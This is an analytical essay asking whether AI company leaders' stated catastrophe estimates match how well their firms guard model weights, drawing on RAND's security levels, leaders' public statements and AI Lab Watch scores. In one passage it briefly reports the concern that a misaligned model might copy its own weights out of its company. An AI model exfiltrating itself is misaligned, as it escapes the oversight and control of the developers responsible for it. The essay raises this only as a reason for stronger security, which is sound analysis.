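# Do AI companies whose leaders give higher catastrophe estimates protect their model weights better?

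## Why a belief in danger should show in the protection of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer's training program uses enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust these numbers until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model. Weight security is how well a developer protects that file from theft by outsiders or employees.

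Some leaders of AI companies have stated an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which many people call p(doom). A few leaders have given 20% or more, while other leaders give no number or play the danger down. If they mean what they say, we would expect the more worried leaders' companies to protect their model weights better. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about what the leaders fear and how free they are to act on it.

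### What a thief gets

The standard account of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization. Most of the expense of building a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips that expense and needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further for new purposes. As Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, none of this takes new research.

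A stolen copy of a model comes without the developer's safeguards. Customers normally reach a model over the internet through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter dangerous answers, watch for suspicious users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 forum post, applies this point to biological weapons. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make such weapons. Only weight security can stop an extremist from stealing a model and so avoiding the filters that can block dangerous requests on the company's own service.

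A developer cannot get leaked or stolen weights back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Thieves can also take the weights before a model's release, while staff are still testing it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, therefore urges companies in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models. Once the developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, however, guarding any particular copy has no value.

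### The RAND security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. They collected 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to an armed break-in, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill, manpower, time and budget. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

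- SL1 should stop amateurs: roughly one person with some training, several days and up to $1,000. Typical measures are multifactor authentication and a log of who has opened sensitive files.
- SL2 should stop professionals in search of easy targets, such as a capable lone hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. The developer keeps the weights on servers only, never on staff laptops, and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.
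- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees. The reference attacker is a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive operations need the approval of more than one person.
- SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies: about 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million. The most capable states can mount more than 100 such operations a year. Typical measures are hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the system, and confidential computing, which keeps the weights inside a protected part of the hardware while the model runs.
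- SL5 concerns the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer stores the weights on a completely isolated network, and nobody enters the site unsupervised. RAND's wording is more cautious here: an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The burden on the defender rises steeply too, and SL4 already calls for much larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity than SL3. RAND's experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed increasingly about the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard, so placing a company at SL3 or SL4 always takes some judgment.

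In 2024 RAND held that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Later work has kept RAND's definitions and made SL5 look somewhat more achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the five levels unchanged but rename them WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research know-how. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their design keeps the weights in sealed enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and physically limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if other defenses fail. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site for running finished models, which companies could build today with proven technology.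 The site's fixed software and limited connectivity make it better suited to national security work than to ordinary commercial service.

### From belief to security

A leader who thinks that powerful models may well cause a catastrophe should expect great harm from a stolen model. That leader should therefore value weight security more than a leader who sees little danger, and the worried leader's company should spend more on it. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, makes an early version of this argument, based on belief in the technology's power rather than its danger. It argues that America's leading AI companies believe they are building the most powerful weapon the country has ever had, and criticizes them for still measuring their security against that of ordinary startups.

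The value of a security measure to a company leader is V = Δq × r × L, where Δq is how much the measure lowers the chance of theft, r is the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, and L is how bad the leader thinks the catastrophe would be. The leader's stated estimate covers every route to catastrophe, so it is not one of these terms, and only the part that comes from theft matters for security. Suppose one leader's estimate is 25%, including 1 percentage point from theft, and another's is 5%, including 3 points from theft. A measure that halves the chance of theft removes half a point of risk for the first leader and one and a half points for the second, so the second has three times as much reason to pay for it despite having the lower estimate.

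A leader's belief in danger should lead to stronger protection of model weights only if the leader thinks theft accounts for a large part of that danger. It clearly does for someone who fears terrorists with biological weapons. The connection is less direct, but still exists, for someone who fears that AI will escape human control. *Lock Down the Labs* describes a state that steals a model able to do AI research, starting a race that leaves no time for safety. Thiergart and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, might copy its own weights out of the company, and that the defenses against this largely overlap with those against foreign states. A leader who mainly expects an accident with the company's own deployed model would gain much less from protecting the weights.

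Even a leader who fears theft might not want better security everywhere. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, presents it as plausible that there is less reason to race to build powerful AI if the loser can steal the winner's model, because winning is then worth less. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan takes the extreme case and argues that if anyone could steal any model, hardly anybody would pay to train one. But this argument concerns the incentives of the whole field, and it gives a company that already trains leading models little reason to leave its own weights exposed.

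A leader may expect the catastrophe from future models and see little harm in the theft of present ones. *Lock Down the Labs* took this view of GPT-4. But Thiergart and colleagues stress that secure buildings and suitable chips take years of planning, so a leader who expects dangerous models by 2028 should already be spending on them, even if current models do not yet have that protection.

The inference also assumes that the leader controls the budget. This is largely true at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will keep control through a special share and that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. The head of a laboratory inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, has to work within the parent company's priorities. Some protections are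 also hard to get even with enough money. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

Finally, rivals must face similar security burdens. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that developers may hold back on security if they believe their peers are not investing in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about risk mitigation in general, where a cautious company can lose customers to a less cautious one. *Lock Down the Labs* observes that a 10% slowdown can be well worth it for the country but not for a single company.

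Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. Its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards different model capabilities require, once committed the company to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the new version drops the pause and turns some protections, including SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The company argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Leaders could make this argument whether or not they sincerely believed in the danger.

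### The commercial motive

Companies have good reasons to guard their weights that are unrelated to catastrophe. A competitor with a copy could sell the same product without paying for the training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, lists what a developer protects by controlling access: subscription revenue, users' dependence on the service, the data users generate, and control of the platform. The developer keeps these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer.

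Good security is therefore weak evidence of belief. Suppose that 90% of companies with worried leaders would reach SL3, and that 75% of the others would too. Learning that a company is at SL3 then multiplies the odds that its leader is worried by only 1.2. If the corresponding figures for SL4 were 30% and 5%, learning that a company is at SL4 would multiply the odds by six. These percentages are invented, but there is some reason to expect such a difference. RAND puts industrial spies in the class of attackers that SL3 should stop, so ordinary commercial motives might be enough to bring a company to about SL3. The business case for going further is weaker, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for public money for measures that single companies cannot justify commercially. That business case may become stronger if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect,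 more of a model's value comes from automated research inside the company, because a theft would then cost the company more.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender if they fail to follow through. Money already spent on a secure data center meets this definition and a probability given in an interview hardly does, but what the spending signals depends on the company. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the general point that the same signal can mean different things in different contexts. *Lock Down the Labs* guessed that Google DeepMind had the best security of the leading laboratories because it could use Google's infrastructure. A company with that advantage can score well on security whatever its leaders believe about the danger.

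### What would count for and against

If belief in danger leads companies to protect their model weights, there should be a positive rank correlation between leaders' stated estimates and weight security. A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same companies agree. With so few companies, only a very high correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance. For five companies without ties, a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time (in 5 of the 120 possible orderings). A strong correlation would be better evidence if it appeared in several independent assessments and held among companies of similar size and business model. The strongest evidence would be a company with a worried leader that paid for protection against states while comparable rivals paid only for the security their business required.

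A correlation near or below zero would count against the inference. So would a worried leader whose company has weaker security than even a purely commercial firm would want. Such a case would be stronger evidence against the inference than good security is for it, because a company also has commercial reasons to protect its weights. Open-weight developers need separate treatment. If their leaders play down the danger, including them would raise the correlation, but because of a decision to release the weights rather than a decision about security spending. A failed prediction would not by itself show that a leader is insincere, since a leader may believe a high estimate and still expect the catastrophe to come by a route that weight security does not block.

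## What company leaders have said about the chance of catastrophe

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each given a numerical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The heads of other leading AI companies have described the danger in words, played it down or hardly mentioned it. The exact wording matters because people use p(doom) for different outcomes. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

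### Dario Amodei, Anthropic

Amodei gave a range of 10% to 25% in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* interpreted that range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species", but Amodei's own descriptions have been broader. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He was probably dividing the possibilities roughly in two, since these add up to 100% and leave out any middling outcome.

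Amodei again gave a range of 10% to 25% in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to a summary of the interview, this time the range was for the collapse of civilization, and he argued that Anthropic's work lowers the probability more than it raises it. His range was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, although AI had advanced a great deal. The range looks more like a lasting statement of concern than a forecast he revises as evidence comes in.

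Someone who stole a model's weights could bring about some of the dangers Amodei describes. According to statements collected by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, he warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years. He has also said that misuse and AI acting autonomously could threaten millions of lives.

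Amodei rejects the label "doomer". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. By September 2026 he sounded more urgent. "We need to slow down," he said in an interview with CBS. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* also quotes him as saying that the industry had lied about the risks for too long.

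### Elon Musk, xAI

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In September 2023 he told US senators only that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero. At a Saudi summit in 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", and journalists have since usually quoted the upper figure. After releasing the model Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would most likely turn out well. He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

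Musk's figures from 2026 come from second-hand reports. In July, *The Economist* asked him whether the risk of killer robots ending civilization was still 10% to 20%, and he did not deny it, according to a Chinese account of the interview, Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026). TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) reports that Senator Cruz recalled Musk giving the same range for the destruction of humanity. In September, Musk told China Media Group that the chance of a good outcome was about 90% and of a bad one about 10%, according to a Russian report, Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). He said that even a 10% risk called for close attention to safety.

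In the *Economist* interview, Musk thought it very likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years. He compared humanity's future position to that of chimpanzees today, but still expected AI to bring great benefits overall. If permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe, his estimate would have to be far above 20%.

### Sam Altman, OpenAI

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Taken literally, that means a probability above 50%, which is higher than any figure Amodei or Musk has given. In 2023 he was still warning of "lights out for all of us". The Future of Life Institute judges that he tempered his warnings after that. In a 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that living through the transition to far more powerful AI would feel "impressive but manageable".

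On July 30, 2026, a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" but refused to give a number or a range (*OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). He said anyone who could give an exact number must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

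Altman sounded more worried in September. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports his view that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop AI development. Two days later, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) described a post in which he said AI could go "very badly" if humans lost control of it, or if one person, company or country used it to gain enormous power. Altman could still think the chance of extinction is "very low" and find the risk intolerable. But he was speaking just after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had set off a public panic about extinction, so he also had reason to sound concerned.

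### Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind

Hassabis has warned of serious danger from AI for years but has given no known number for the chance of catastrophe. He has said that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, compared the technology to nuclear energy, and called AI systems that deceive people "incredibly dangerous". TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that in July 2026 he asked for urgent action before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most mental work. That October he told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents involving AI were "early warning shots". He said that current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could follow within a year or two if security did not catch up. The News International's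 *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports these remarks.

### Leaders who seldom mention the risk or dismiss it

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called AI deception a "longer-term" and "theoretical" risk and said his company focuses more on risks it can see today. The Future of Life Institute counts him and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as the strongest opponents of existential concerns among the major companies. LeCun called such concerns "complete B.S." But in 2024 Zuckerberg said he lies awake worrying about an untrustworthy actor, such as a hostile government, having extremely powerful AI. That fear gives him a good reason to prevent the theft of model weights, whatever he thinks about extinction.

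Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". His colleague Brad Smith, however, called the year "sobering" at the Dublin summit in October 2026 and argued for safety brakes and new laws. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI.

Leaders of Chinese AI companies vary in how much they say about extreme risks. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely speaks in public, and Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, has warned that AI will shake society by taking people's jobs, which is a different kind of danger from catastrophe. Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, went further than most American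 leaders in October 2025, when he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is useful for comparing leaders of different companies because they could all choose whether to sign the same wording.

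Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed. Other signers included Anthropic co-founders Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah; OpenAI board member Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba; and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. For xAI, the Future of Life Institute lists two co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, but not Musk. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed, and the institute lists no signers from Meta.

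The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%. We can use the signatures to distinguish leaders who acknowledge the risk from most of those who do not, but not to rank the signers by how likely they think extinction is.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Amodei's 25% was for a broader outcome, that things go "really, really badly". Extinction within ten years is only one way that could happen, so Hubinger's estimate for the broader outcome must be at least as high as his estimate for extinction, and it could well be above 25%.

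Amodei and Musk generally don't say what period their estimates cover. A 20% chance of catastrophe over a century would mean much less danger per year than a 20% chance over a decade, and less reason to pay for better security now.

Other estimates depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. If someone thought that loss was 90% likely under this condition, and the condition was 20% likely to hold, the overall chance of losing control in this way would be 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Interviewers rarely ask whether a leader's estimate is conditional or overall.

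Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but that he is optimistic about p(doom) because humanity becomes more likely to unite against the risk as it rises. His optimism takes that response into account, while another leader might state the risk before any response, so their statements may be hard to compare.

Critics object to giving such figures at all. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support them and that a percentage makes a guess look more authoritative than it is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gives a range of 10% to 20% but says that anyone offering such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling". This is a strong objection to using the figures as forecasts. It matters less for comparing leaders' estimates with their companies' security, because a gut feeling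 can still influence what a leader spends money on. But it means we can learn almost nothing from a difference of a few percentage points.

### Four tiers

Sorting the leaders into four broad tiers is better than ranking them by exact percentages, which would be misleading. The tiers are based on what each leader has said in public, with more weight on recent statements.

| Tier | Leader | Main basis | Main doubt |
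|---|---|---|---|
| High number | Amodei (Anthropic) | 25% in 2025; 10% to 25% in 2023 and 2026 | His range overlaps Musk's |
| Slightly lower number | Musk (xAI) | Up to 20%; about 10% in September 2026 | He thinks loss of control very likely |
| Risk acknowledged, no number | Altman (OpenAI) | Warnings in 2023 and 2026 | He called the odds of extinction "very low" |
| Risk acknowledged, no number | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Regular warnings | He may privately hold a high estimate |
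| Risk acknowledged, no number | Zhang (Z.ai) | Signed the 2025 call for a prohibition | His company says little about extreme risks |
| Risk seldom mentioned or dismissed | Zuckerberg (Meta) | Focuses on present risks | He fears hostile actors with powerful AI |
| Risk seldom mentioned or dismissed | Nadella (Microsoft) | Not worried about AGI in 2023 | The remark is old, and Smith now urges caution |
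| Risk seldom mentioned or dismissed | Mensch (Mistral) | Does not believe in AGI | The remark is not about catastrophe |
| Risk seldom mentioned or dismissed | Liang (DeepSeek) and Alibaba Cloud's leaders | Near silence | Silence is not disbelief |

The case for placing Amodei in a higher tier than Musk is weak. It rests mainly on two answers that are roughly comparable because both men divided the future into a good and a bad outcome. Amodei gave the bad outcome a 25% chance in September 2025, and Musk gave it about 10% a year later. Musk's remarks about losing control suggest the opposite ranking, so any calculation that uses the tiers should also be run with both men in the same tier.

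Ranking the leaders who gave no number below Musk is reasonable for Altman, since few people would call a 10% chance of extinction "very low". For Hassabis and Zhang it is only a convention, since either might give a higher figure than Amodei if he were willing to give one. The tiers therefore rank leaders by what they have said, which may differ from what they believe.

### Whose belief counts

The argument that leaders who fear catastrophe will invest more in security applies to people who can decide how much a company spends on it. That is a reason to use the chief executive's estimate rather than Hubinger's. Hubinger is a senior employee with expert knowledge of the danger, and he can argue for better security, but he does not set Anthropic's budget. The choice hardly matters here, because he and Amodei are both very worried.

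Whether to count board members' views matters more at OpenAI, because counting them might move the company to a higher tier. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who sits on the board's safety committee, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is much more alarming than Altman's "very low". But Christiano joined the board only in September 2026, so he cannot have influenced OpenAI's earlier security measures as a board member.

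For Google DeepMind, the relevant leader could be Hassabis or Pichai, who runs its parent company, Google. The Future of Life Institute described Hassabis as chief executive in 2025, while The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) calls him cofounder and chair. Pichai told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out, but he has also called the underlying risk high. Either man's statements would therefore put the company in the third tier, though Pichai's would fit it less well.

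### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people think AI leaders exaggerate the danger for commercial reasons. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and frightened politicians might pass rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Some people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic expected to go public. Critics, reportedly including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, have accused Amodei of thinking that only he can build AI safely and of wanting to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" in an interview with Fortune (2025).

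The main reply to the claim that warnings of extinction are good for business is that most chiefs of large technology companies play down the danger. Besides Zuckerberg and Nadella, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Their companies have made huge sums from AI, so if such warnings helped business, we would expect these leaders to issue them too.

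This is a good reply to the claim that the whole industry uses fear to sell AI, but a weaker one to suspicions about a particular company. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it could benefit from public fear in a way that Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone, could not. Altman's warnings softened as OpenAI grew, which could mean that he adjusted his message to suit his business or that he became less worried.

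Actions that cost money are better evidence of what leaders believe than their words. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that withholding the Mythos model from public release because of its hacking abilities had hurt Anthropic commercially. That could still work as advertising, since customers may want a model that its maker considers too dangerous to release. He also said that cutting off access from China had cost several hundred million dollars, a significant share of revenue at the time. That is hard to see as advertising, but it is not clear evidence of a high p(doom) either, because Amodei also wants to keep China from leading in AI for the sake of America and democracy.

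## AI Lab Watch's scores for weight security

AI Lab Watch was a website where Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, graded leading AI companies on safety. He scored security as a separate category, in which no company got more than 5%. The scores reflect how well the companies were preparing for much more powerful models than they had at the time, so they are a poor guide to how hard it was to steal a model in 2025.

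### The 2024 site and the 2025 scorecard

Stein-Perlman launched the site on April 30, 2024, without funding or ties to any organization. He collected actions he thought AI companies should take to reduce extreme risks, then graded the companies on them. His categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, internal governance and security.

One reader soon objected that the security scores seemed reversed, because large technology companies have spent years learning to protect their cloud services and startups such as Anthropic and OpenAI have not. Stein-Perlman shared that impression, but replied that it was hard to measure a company's security with objective criteria and public information. He asked for criteria that would show what Google did well. Someone mentioned that Google's staff log in with physical security keys, which other companies do not reliably use, but could not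 say what a good checklist would look like.

Another reader objected to giving companies credit for security they had only promised, and wanted them to demonstrate it. He could think of no fully convincing way to show that a company was merely capable of good security. His closest suggestion was a server for running models that well-funded professional hackers had tried and failed to break into.

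In October 2024 Stein-Perlman published *What AI companies should do*, a list of the actions he thought developers of very powerful AI should prioritize. He called the list incomplete and warned that some details might be wrong. In 2025 he rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, as he explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Visitors could click on a company, a category or a single score to read the information behind it.

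He stopped updating the site in September 2025, so the scores don't reflect anything companies have built since then or Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework.

### What the security criterion requires

To score well on security, a company must be preparing to protect its model weights and code by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research. The protection must hold even against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, a standard that is essentially RAND's SL5.

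Stein-Perlman's example of a great speed-up was AI that helps a company as much as making its employees work ten times faster would. He estimated that it would make AI progress only about three times faster, because progress depends more on computing power than on labor.

He chose this point because the theft of such a model could start a race that leaves little time for safety, as he argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Some people discussing the problem on the same forum were less worried, because a thief who takes a model its developer has used for a while will still be behind. But a thief might take the weights as soon as training ends, which would remove most of the developer's lead.

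A company might also want to wait until better models can help with security work. Stein-Perlman partly agreed. He suggested that companies concentrate for now on work that AI will not speed up much and work that will let AI do more of the rest later. But he thought reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. He based this on conversations with security specialists and said he did not know the details.

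The aim is therefore to be able to switch to SL5 quickly when needed. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of 2025 and did not want companies to operate at SL5 that year. He thought even a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would be rushing it.

The same post sets out what he wanted from companies. Ideally they would sprint for SL5. A company that found this too costly should instead:

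- keep its security substantially better than that of other companies
- prepare to demonstrate that its security is relatively good
- say publicly that the security situation is bad because developers are rushing
- try to coordinate with other companies, so that they can all improve without one of them bearing the cost alone.

Better security can cost a great deal, but a leader who feared theft could immediately admit in public that the situation is bad, without needing a security budget.

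### The scores and why they are so low

According to a copy of the site, the last security scores were 5% for Google DeepMind, 3% for Anthropic, and 0% for OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. The order of the top two is uncertain because copying can mix up a table's columns, and a gap of two percentage points would mean little anyway. The safer conclusion is that two companies scored slightly above zero and the other five tied at zero.

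A company can score zero and still have some protection for its weights. For example, it could have all the SL3 measures and be able to stop a criminal gang, but have done nothing to prepare for a top-priority operation by a foreign state. It would deserve a very low score under this criterion despite having better security than most businesses.

Companies also get no credit for security they cannot show. This probably lowers Google DeepMind's score the most, since many people believe Google's security is good but outsiders cannot easily check it. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a company cannot simply choose to demonstrate its security level. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of evidence as well as poor preparation.

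Still, there is some reason to doubt that the companies' hidden security is excellent. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is likely to become less common. Even SL2 does not allow weights on laptops.

Security also looked weak compared with some of the companies' other safety work. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published reasonable plans for preventing customers from misusing their models, with decent evidence that the safeguards were robust. These plans relied on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards against misuse. He credited Anthropic with some good work on misaligned AI, and Google DeepMind with a plan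 for it that was good in the abstract. But he thought no company was on track to protect future weights from states.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* offers an explanation for part of this contrast. It describes misuse through a company's own service, where companies had made the most progress, as a relatively small problem that developers largely know how to solve. He considered weight theft and misalignment much larger and harder problems.

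### What the companies planned to do

In 2025 Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies' safety frameworks and concluded that they were not planning to secure the weights that would matter most. Most of the plans stopped at SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful AI. He separately audited what companies claimed about their current models.

**Anthropic** was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Its framework used its own AI Safety Levels (ASL), and ASL-4 security is comparable to RAND's SL5. Anthropic said ASL-4 security "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", but left the details for later. Stein-Perlman thought this was hardly better than "trust us" without more of a plan.

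Anthropic was to have this protection in place once its AI could dramatically accelerate progress, which the August post interprets as making algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast. Amodei had said that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Stein-Perlman saw no sign that Anthropic could keep states out by then. This criticism is particularly relevant to Amodei's sincerity because it relies on his own forecast rather than a critic's.

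**Google DeepMind** recommended RAND security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the dangerous capability. It reserved SL4 for AI that could fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost, and recommended SL3 for slightly less capable systems. Even if the company followed these recommendations, it would be one level short of what the scorecard requires. Stein-Perlman also found that the plan lacked the details to make it credible and that outsiders had no way to hold the company to it.

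**OpenAI** had a security standard for models with "High" capability and said it would define a stricter one for "Critical" capability. The "High" standard did not specify which attackers it was meant to stop. Stein-Perlman thought its themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better, but found it too vague for anyone to tell whether OpenAI was meeting it.

He also thought OpenAI had set the threshold for Critical safeguards very high. For AI research, a model would reach it if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. If OpenAI waited for the fivefold speed-up, it could introduce its strictest security after the threefold speed-up that Stein-Perlman associated with a need for SL5.

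xAI said nothing about future security. Stein-Perlman did not examine the plans of Meta, Microsoft or DeepSeek in the same way, but wrote that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "doing basically nothing on safety".

The three companies with more developed plans had also left themselves room to do less than they planned. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that it said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remained more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

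Stein-Perlman therefore expected companies to abandon their plans when strong security became expensive. In 2026, Anthropic made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry, which partly supports that prediction.

He attributed the weak plans to competition, though he said a company adopting SL5 alone might gain by becoming the US government's preferred partner. Companies could in principle agree to improve together, but they cannot see each other's security, so they have reason to suspect each other of doing less than they agreed. If he is right, a leader could sincerely fear catastrophe and still run a company that scores close to zero.

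Competition is a weaker excuse for keeping quiet about inadequate security than for having it. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to say publicly when they fell short of it. He expected them to name SL5 for AI that made their employees ten times as productive. These statements would help outsiders distinguish a leader who is worried but constrained from one who sees little need for protection.

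### Doubts about the numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuilt scorecard, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would leave out real information.

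Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. For security, 100% fairly clearly means that a company would be well prepared to stop the most capable attackers in time. The difference between 3% and 5% is much less clear, as is how much work a company would have to do to move from one to the other.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one of the site's designers defends the scores as a guide to where readers should look. He recommends the categories in which companies differ most or scores are especially high or low. Security qualifies because its scores are so low, but they hardly differ between companies. They are therefore better evidence that the whole industry was unprepared than that one company was more careful than another.

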